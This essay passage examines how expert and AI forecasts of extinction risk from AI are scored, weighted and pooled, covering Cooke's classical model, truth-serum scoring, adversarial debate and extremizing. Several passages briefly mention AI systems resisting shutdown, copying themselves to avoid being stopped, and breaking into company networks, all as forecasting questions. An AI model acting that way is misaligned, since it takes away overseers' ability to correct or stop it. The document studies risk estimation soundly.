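AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, which would ease the shortage of scored forecasts. On questions that can be checked soon, they have caught up with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete.

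*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. Combining all 274 bots gave a much worse result than combining the best ten.

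The questions in these contests are short-term. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists, for example, the average American petrol price in April 2026 and how warm March would be. Alexander points to two weaknesses of AI forecasters that matter more for catastrophic risk. About a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and researchers think they are still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. Estimates of AI risk depend on many such conditions. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as did the humans they competed against.

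Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's no-deadline question about extinction from AI advances. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

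Such close agreement is less impressive than it would be among independent experts, because language models learn from largely the same human texts, including the published surveys. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. All 241 readings can share one error, as with the thermometers from one factory. The models released since March 2026 agreed even more closely than the older ones, which could be due to better knowledge or more shared training data.

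Two findings are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models set to reason for longer gave about the same estimate, but their ranges extended higher. Neither finding shows that the higher numbers are more accurate, since the expensive models may just have been trained differently or on different texts.

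The good record of AI forecasters adds little support to the 10% estimate. The most accurate ones are mostly specialised forecasting systems, while Kauk used general-purpose models without web access, and neither kind has a record on events decades away. A useful experiment would be to train a model on texts with all published estimates of the risk removed and see whether it still estimated 10%.

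## Can the more reliable experts be identified and given more weight?

Analysts can test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. In engineering and public health, this usually gives slightly better estimates than weighting all experts equally. But nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way. Other methods don't require a known outcome, but they measure honesty, consistency or knowledge of other people's opinions, none of which guarantees a good estimate.

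### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of weighting experts by performance. Analysts have used this "classical model" to estimate risks from nuclear accidents, volcanoes, contaminated food and melting ice sheets.

The experts answer "seed questions" as well as the questions of real interest. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from an American study of food poisoning, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw minced beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.

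Experts express their uncertainty about such a number by stating three values for each question: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those probabilities. Let *p*ᵢ stand for the four probabilities, and *s*ᵢ for the share of the *N* true answers that fell in each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, starts from the quantity

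2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

This is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large through bad luck (statisticians calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). A score near 0 means that bad luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

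Someone who knows very little can still be well calibrated by giving suitably wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. Let *r*ᵢ be the share of the whole range of plausible answers that each interval covers. The information score for one question is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

and the analyst averages it over the seed questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

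An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, as long as the calibration score reaches a cutoff. Below the cutoff, the weight is zero. To choose the cutoff, the software tries several, scores each resulting weighted average on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose average scores best. The cutoff also prevents experts from gaining, in the long run, by stating ranges they don't believe.

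Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about percentages. The figures are invented.

| Expert | Typical three values | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 50% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 49.5% |
| C | 48, 50, 52 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.58 | 0.5% |

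Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, and six of the ten true answers fall outside them. A calibrated expert would expect only one to. C's information score is almost five times A's, but C's calibration score is about 1/460 of A's, so C has almost no influence. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove C altogether, and a cutoff of 0.5 would also remove B, so that only A's answers would count.

The near-tie between A and B is fragile. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts with the same hits as A and B who had given identical ranges. They differed only in that the lower-scoring expert had four medians that were exactly right. The method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval, so this expert scored lower for being correct. If B had scored 0.83 like A, B's weight would have been 68%. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such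 differences and treat scores above about 0.05 as good enough, but the weights depend on the exact scores.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. If most experts stated their uncertainty well, there would be little reason to weight them differently.

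Some of the differences between experts could still be luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took 49 panels and randomly reassigned each panel's answers among imaginary experts, 1,000 times. If luck explained all the differences, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce that result in only two or three panels, so some experts are consistently better than others at this task.

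It is harder to tell whether the weights help on new questions, because analysts seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about. Scoring the weights on the same seed questions used to set them makes the method look better than it is. Scored this way, performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores them on the rest.

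In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen raised this problem and tested the method by leaving out one seed question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which would happen about 21% of the time if the two methods were equally good. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split the seed questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 2014, and Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights.

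| Test | Seed questions held back | Performance weights won |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | Every possible selection | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

Colson and Cooke argue that Clemen's test was biased against performance weights, because leaving out one question always favours whoever did badly on it. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% probability of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. But if one tail is left out, the remaining tosses include an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted average gives the missing tail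 a probability of only 32%. The same thing happens in reverse when a head is left out.

That is a good explanation of why Clemen's result was weaker, but the later record isn't as strong as it looks. The 49 studies include the earlier 33, and Cooke, who devised the method, took part in three of the five tests. Performance weights also did very badly in some studies. In one on the effectiveness of surgery, they scored less than half as well as equal weights.

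In the 49 studies, performance weights scored 1.63 times as high as equal weights on the product of calibration and information. The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable range, but someone worried about overconfident experts may not want to give up calibration for narrower ranges.

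Cooke and colleagues also compared single best guesses. The typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted combination, and 1.46 times the error of an equally weighted combination of their full ranges. These ratios imply that equal weights produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weights. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them, which can be done without seed questions.

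### Objections to the scores

In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the classical model's weights gave all the weight to a single expert. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, object to this and to the work that seed questions require. They propose a statistical model that needs no seed questions and groups experts who reason alike, so that a large faction doesn't dominate. On 45 earlier studies, it did better than the classical model by a different standard, the logarithmic score, which rewards giving a high probability to what turned out to be true.

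Cooke replies that an expert with zero weight hasn't been wasted, because others in the panel have usually supplied the same information. But which experts receive weight can depend on which seed questions are used. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%.

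A newer objection is that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when they aren't, well-calibrated experts can score badly. Suppose ten seed questions ask about economic growth in ten countries in the same year, and a financial crisis hits all of them. Most of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, so an expert who gave reasonable ranges will look badly calibrated because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that should have failed 5%. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

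Each additional question of the same kind helps less than the last. Calleo calculates that if the surprises on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones. A panel on AI risk would face this problem immediately, because the answers to most near-term questions about AI depend on how fast the whole field is moving.

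### Seed questions for an unprecedented catastrophe

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how closely they resemble the real ones. They prefer questions about future outcomes in the same field, followed by questions about either past facts from the same field that the experts haven't seen or future outcomes in a neighbouring field. Questions about past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

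When something has never happened, analysts have to base seed questions on similar cases. Hanea and Nane mention a panel on a parasite that had begun to attack a new species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the seed questions covered the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Together, they tested knowledge of both the parasite and the oyster.

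One could try the same for catastrophic risks. Experts on engineered pandemics could estimate how many laboratory infections an unpublished report will list, or how many countries a known virus reached before anyone closed a border. Experts on AI could predict how many of next year's models will resist shutdown in safety tests, or how long companies will take to notice an AI system that has broken into their networks. Such questions test knowledge of the early steps towards disaster, but not whether an expert knows what would happen at the last step, when an AI far more capable than people is trying to kill them or has no interest in keeping them alive.

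Giving experts more weight on the last step because they did well on the early ones assumes that their skill carries over. Hanea and Nane say we do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields. They also cite two studies in which experts who were good at stating ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on one another. An estimate of extinction risk relies heavily on judgements about how quantities depend on one another.

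The classical model also deals with quantities, such as the number of infected samples, rather than yes-or-no questions such as "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" A version for yes-or-no questions exists, but analysts have hardly used it, and it needs many more seed questions. As shown earlier, if one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, finding out which is more accurate could take more than 600 independent questions.

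The short-run questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk were rough seed questions. Accuracy on the first 38 had almost no correlation with estimates of the long-term risks, so weighting participants by that accuracy would probably have barely changed the average estimates. A valid seed question must have an answer that will be known within a few years, that experts can't look up, and that gives us reason to think whoever gets it right understands how the catastrophe would happen. For AI, it is easy to find questions that meet the first two conditions, but nobody has yet shown that any of them meets the third.

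### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a way to reward honest answers when nobody will ever learn the truth. Respondents to a "Bayesian truth serum" choose an answer and also predict what share of the group will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer *k* and predicts shares *y*ⱼ receives the score

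ln(*x*ₖ/*ȳ*ₖ) + Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ⱼ is the share of people who chose answer *j*, and *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *k* (the average of their logarithms, converted back). The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part penalizes poor predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has heard arguments that probably convinced others too, so they expect that view to be more common than a sceptic would. Each respondent therefore expects the group to underestimate how common their own view is. If the others answer honestly, each respondent's best strategy is to answer honestly too.

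Suppose 40% of experts say that the risk from AI is above 10%, and predict that 35% of the group will say so. The other 60% say it isn't, and predict that 20% of the group will say it is. The geometric mean of all the experts' predictions for "above 10%" is 25%, so the first part of the score for that answer is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. For the opposite answer, it is −0.20. After the penalties for inaccurate predictions, the experts who said "above 10%" score 0.46 and the others score −0.31.

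Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the truth serum in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 American psychologists about research misconduct. They promised some respondents a donation to charity that would rise with the honesty of their answers, as measured by the method. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The method therefore seems able to get experts to give answers they would rather hide, which would help where researchers fear ridicule or displeasing their employer.

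Honest experts can still be wrong, so in 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed picking whichever answer is more popular than the group predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the rule correctly picks it. Over several sets of questions, this rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

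The rule works for state capitals because a minority knows a fact and also knows that others don't. In the dispute about AI, both sides think they are that minority. An answer can also be more popular than people predicted because a mistake has spread faster than they realised. If a weak argument for doom, or for complacency, had persuaded many researchers in the past year, the rule would favour its conclusion.

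### Paying people to predict other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring, a simpler method that the tournament used for its long-run questions, rewards people for predicting another group's median forecast. If forecasters expect that group to work hard and come close to the truth, their best strategy is to forecast as accurately as they can.

Ezra Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in 2021 on questions whose answers would become known. People paid by this method were about as accurate as people paid according to what happened. In a second study, skilled forecasters used the method to estimate how many deaths various policies against COVID-19 would prevent. Those estimates can't be checked against outcomes, because nobody can observe what happens both with and without a policy.

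The experiment shows that the method can make people try harder, but not that it can correct an error both groups share. The method pays people to find the median of a large group, and that median includes any error the group's members share, so a forecaster who discovers the error and corrects for it will lose money to one who repeats it.

The tournament's results show why this matters. Hadshar compares all participants with the fifth who had the best reciprocal scores:

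| Group | Everyone's median for extinction through AI by 2100 | Median of the best-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

Trusting only the AI experts who scored high on predicting other people's forecasts would cut the group's estimate by a factor of more than twelve, but that figure comes from five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they were no better at predicting experts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert who shared the superforecasters' outlook would have found them easier to predict. A high score may therefore identify people who resemble superforecasters, whether or not superforecasters are right about AI.

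### Checking whether answers fit together

An expert's probabilities can contradict each other, in which case at least one is wrong whatever happens. Extinction by 2050 would also be extinction by 2100, so the earlier date shouldn't get a higher probability. Similarly, extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction through AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes. Suppose an expert gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving this century, and extinction by 2100 a 10% chance if it does. Those answers imply that the risk of extinction by 2100 is at least 9%. If the same expert puts that risk at 3% when asked about it directly, at least one of the three numbers needs to change.

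Analysts can also measure how much a person's estimates contradict each other. Suppose someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. The nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 55% and 45%, and the distance between the two pairs is the size of the contradiction. In "coherence weighting", analysts replace the original estimates with the nearest consistent ones and give more weight to people whose estimates needed less correction.

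There is fair evidence that giving more weight to people whose probabilities are coherent improves short-run forecasts. Guanchun Wang and colleagues applied this method in 2011 to nearly half a million probability estimates that some 16,000 people had made about the 2008 American presidential election, and found it more accurate than a simple average. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues reported in 2013 that, in two further studies, it improved on equal weights by up to 30%. It also gave less weight to people who write "50%" to mean that they have no idea, since someone who gives 50% to each of three outcomes, only one of which can happen, has assigned 150% in total.

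The usual distance measure is poor at detecting errors in very small probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 0.001% chance by 2100 has made a tenfold error, since the probability by the later date can't be lower. But correcting it changes the forecast by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities would catch the error.

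Respondents can also be consistent without knowing anything about the subject. Someone who answers 0% to every question about catastrophe will pass all these checks, and so will a well-built chatbot. Passing them therefore doesn't show that an estimate is sensible. The checks are easy to add to any survey, and they are best at finding careless respondents and muddled reasoning.

### Does argument expose bad reasoning?

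A long debate with capable opponents might reveal whether some experts hold their views for bad reasons. The tournament had produced little agreement, but critics suspected that participants had been too busy with other questions to absorb the arguments about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a follow-up in April and May 2023 that gave participants a better chance to do so. In this "adversarial collaboration", opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds.

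The 22 participants were split into two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The concerned group consisted mostly of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants read background material, debated in an online forum, and met someone from the other group by video every two weeks so that each could summarise the other's views. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative.

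They forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

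At the end, the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The estimates had moved only slightly, and little of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the new attention to AI from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Some sceptics raised their estimates and almost as many lowered them.

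Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They also largely agreed that powerful AI would come. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors accounts for only part of the gap. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group still gave a 32% chance and the sceptics 1%.

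The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable in that time. The sceptics spread this risk over the whole millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing.

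The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how likely each answer was and how much it would move a typical pair of opponents. On average, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said that such demonstrations would move them more than theory. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

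The sceptics started their forecasts from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable, and neither side could have found evidence within eight weeks to settle which one fits AI better.

We can't tell from the result which group is less reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants because they disagreed, which may have encouraged them to defend their side, and 22 people is a small sample. But the project gives some reason to doubt that long debate will expose unreliable experts. At least one group was far from the truth, even though its members were attentive, well informed and able to state the case against their own view.

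One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people expect their peers to change their minds only if important new evidence appears, but people may also want to agree with their friends. Either way, the members of each group partly rely on one another's judgement, so eleven similar estimates from one side are much weaker evidence than eleven independent ones.

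## How should differing estimates be combined?

When nobody can tell which experts are reliable, the formula used to combine their estimates determines how much influence an unreliable one has. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Common formulas give a pooled estimate (a single probability for the group) anywhere from 1% to 12%.

### Four rules and one example

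- The arithmetic mean is 12.2%. It assumes that each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right.
- The median is 1%. It assumes that most of the answers are sound, or that errors are as often too high as too low.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of answers from each end and averages the rest. Without the 0.01% and the 50%, it is 3.7%. It assumes that unreliable answers are few and extreme.
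- The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the fifth root. The result is odds of about 1 to 98, or 1.0%. It assumes that an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so the rule is also known as logarithmic pooling.

The table shows what happens to each pooled estimate when one expert changes their answer.

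| Rule | Original answers | 0.01% becomes one in ten billion | 50% becomes 99% | 1% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.065% | 2.5% | 6.0% |

The mean gives experts with high estimates more influence than those with low ones. One of five experts can raise it by up to 20 percentage points, but the expert who said 0.01% can't noticeably lower it by giving an even lower estimate.

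The geometric pool lets one person change the result greatly by giving an extreme estimate. In a group of five, cutting one answer by a factor of a million cuts the pooled odds by the fifth root of a million, or about 16. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled estimate zero. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that if someone else answers 100%, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. One person matters less in a larger group. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' highest estimate was 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. Dividing one answer by that much in a group of 85 forecasters would cut the pooled odds by only about a quarter.

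At least one in twenty of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered 0% to the no-deadline question, so an analyst who wants a geometric pool has to replace the zeros with small positive numbers. If a tenth of the answers are zeros, replacing them with one in a million instead of one in a thousand halves the pooled odds, and the analyst can't tell from the data which replacement is right.

The median doesn't change when an expert above it raises their estimate or an expert below it lowers theirs. It can still jump when an estimate moves from one side of the median to the other, as the last column shows, because there are gaps between the estimates.

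### The case for the mean

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for cases in which one expert has taken all the evidence into account, the others have nothing to add, and we don't know which expert that is. If each of the five is equally likely to be that expert, there is a one in five chance that the right probability is 50%, a one in five chance that it is 10%, and so on. The average of these probabilities is 12.2%.

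In the 2023 debate about AI between sceptical and concerned forecasters, the groups ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The mean of these figures is 10% and their geometric pool is 1.7%. Every concerned participant had given more than 1.7%, and the highest sceptic had given 2%, so the geometric pool falls where hardly anyone thought the answer was. Similarly, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) warns that when experts' ranges barely overlap, logarithmic pooling can put most of the probability between them.

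The mean also keeps totals consistent. In the post's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The mean gives every event one third. The geometric pool gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%, and the median gives each 25%, which adds up to 75%. An analyst can rescale the numbers to 100%, but then the pooled probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. With the geometric pool or the median, the pooled risks from separate causes of extinction may not add up to the pooled risk from all of them.

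A reader of the post replied with the example of a lottery ticket. Nine people put its chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a very good bet. Another reader answered with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine say 1 in 100 million because a sequence of that length would rarely turn up by chance. The tenth has searched a database, found the sequence in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The majority is right about the ticket but the tenth person is right about the virus, so no formula that uses only the ten numbers can get both right.

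### The case for the geometric pool

Replacing an estimate of 0.1% with 0.001% barely changes a mean that also includes a 10%, even though the two estimates express very different beliefs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites as an advantage of logarithmic pooling that it takes experts seriously when they assign very low probabilities. Such probabilities take a lot of evidence to justify, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the rule as averaging the experts' evidence. This works only if the experts based their low numbers on evidence. Some have instead multiplied a long chain of guesses, or copied a tiny probability from a calculation without asking whether the calculation could be wrong.

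Another argument for the geometric pool is that it gives the same answer whether we update on new evidence before or after pooling, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose a laboratory accident happens, and all five experts agree that it was ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric pool gives 9.3% either way, while the mean gives 31% if we update first and 58% if we pool first. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls the geometric pool the most natural method for which the order doesn't matter.

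Supporters of the mean can reply that an expert who thought a catastrophe likely had also given the accident a higher probability, so the accident should increase our trust in that expert. If we update the experts' weights as well as their estimates, the mean gives 58% in either order. The argument therefore favours the geometric pool only if the experts' weights should stay fixed.

The forecasting record slightly favours the geometric pool. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 people had answered, and the geometric pool did better than the mean and the median. It also did better on 899 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The table gives the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

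| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching from the mean to the geometric pool. The platform's forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, where the rules give fairly similar results. The comparison is therefore little help in deciding how to combine extinction estimates, which differ by many powers of ten.

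### The case for the median and for trimming

The breakdown point of a rule for combining estimates is the share of bad answers needed to push the result past every sound answer. When the sound answers are close to zero, a tiny share of bad ones can push the mean that far. The median breaks down only when at least half of the answers are bad, which is why the bounds on the 2023 survey's median held up well against bad answers.

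The drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how far the other estimates are from it. If the experts who said 10% and 50% found a design flaw in a reactor and raised their estimates to 90% and 99%, the median would still be 1%. It would be the same whether those two experts were alarmists or had good evidence.

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study how well trimming works against deliberate sabotage. In their model, each expert reports "high" or "low" for an event. Honest experts report the evidence they received. The saboteurs know the truth, see everyone else's reports and coordinate their own. Guo and Kong look for the rule that, in the worst case, falls least short of a judge who knows how the honest experts' evidence is related.

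If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and the saboteurs are not too numerous, the best rule is a trimmed mean. With *k* saboteurs among *n* experts, it drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest. If *x* experts say "high", and *x* is between *k* and *n* − *k*, the forecast is

(*x* − *k*) ÷ (*n* − 2*k*)

Suppose that two of ten experts are saboteurs and seven of the ten report "high". Dropping the two highest and two lowest reports leaves five "high" reports out of six, or 83%, whereas the plain mean is 70%. The damage that saboteurs can do depends on their share of the group, not their number. If an analyst misjudges the number of saboteurs, *k*, the estimate gets worse roughly in proportion to the mistake.

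Guo and Kong also find that if the penalty is the squared distance, the usual way to grade probabilities, the best rule depends on how accurate the honest experts are. If the analyst doesn't know that, the safest forecast in the worst case is whatever the analyst believed before hearing from the experts. This holds even when there are no saboteurs. The worst case is very pessimistic, but analysts of catastrophic risks normally don't know how accurate the experts are.

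They tested the rules on 100 image-recognition programs, then added programs that always contradicted the majority of the original 100. Averaging performed much worse as more of these were added, while a simple majority vote, the yes-or-no version of the median, stayed close to the best rule. When they instead added a few programs that answered at random, averaging did better than the robust rule. Guarding against sabotage can therefore make the combined estimate worse when a few experts are merely careless.

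The proof covers yes-or-no reports and doesn't carry over to a survey of probabilities. When Guo and Kong allowed a wider range of reports, a small group of saboteurs could do serious damage. For rare events, trimming equally from both ends of a list like the one in the five-expert example also mostly amounts to disregarding the most pessimistic expert. In that example, trimming lowered the mean from 12.2% to 3.7%, almost entirely because it removed the 50% estimate.

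### Extremizing

All four rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two people who start at 50% and independently find evidence that counts three to one against a claim. Each now says 25%. Anyone who has both pieces of evidence should say 10%, because together they count nine to one against the claim.

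Extremizing tries to correct for this by pushing the pooled estimate further from 50%. The analyst raises the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^*d*

In the example, the pooled odds are 1 to 3, and squaring them (*d* = 2) gives 1 to 9, or 10%. Satopää and colleagues found that an extremized geometric pool was the most accurate rule on their geopolitical questions. On the Metaculus questions, a power of about 1.5 lowered the squared error from 0.116 to 0.111, but that power was chosen after the outcomes were known. A power of 2.5 scored worse under a rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

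The right power depends on what the experts know. *Every pooling rule has its world* works this out for two experts. If their evidence is independent and they report it accurately, the right power is 2. If both exaggerate their log odds by a factor *k*, it is 2/*k*, so their estimates need no extremizing if they exaggerate twofold. Their estimates also need no extremizing if both experts are repeating the same evidence. In 2021 Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a power of about 1.73 for large groups, assuming that each additional expert contributes less new information than the last. They were averaging quantities, so applying their result to log odds takes an extra step.

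The choice of power matters a great deal for catastrophic risks. The geometric pool of the five experts' estimates is 1.0%. A power of 1.5 lowers it to 0.10%, a power of 1.73 to 0.036%, and a power of 2.5 to about one in 94,000. Extremizing can therefore turn a worrying estimate into a negligible one without any new information about the danger.

Extremizing also magnifies shared errors. If everyone in a field puts the odds ten times too low because of the same flawed argument, squaring the pooled odds makes them a hundred times too low. AI researchers have mostly read the same papers, so extremizing their answers would count the same evidence several times.

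Extremizing can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. The formula assumes that the experts started from 50% before they saw any evidence. Suppose instead that two experts started from 0.1%, because catastrophes are rare, and independent evidence raised each estimate to 1%. Each expert's evidence made the catastrophe about ten times as likely, so their combined estimate should be about 9%. Extremizing with a power of 2 gives 0.01%. On Metaculus, analysts can replace 50% with the share of past questions that came true, about 36%, and this improves the results. No such record exists for human extinction, so we don't know whether to adjust the experts' estimates up or down.

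### A model in which some experts know nothing

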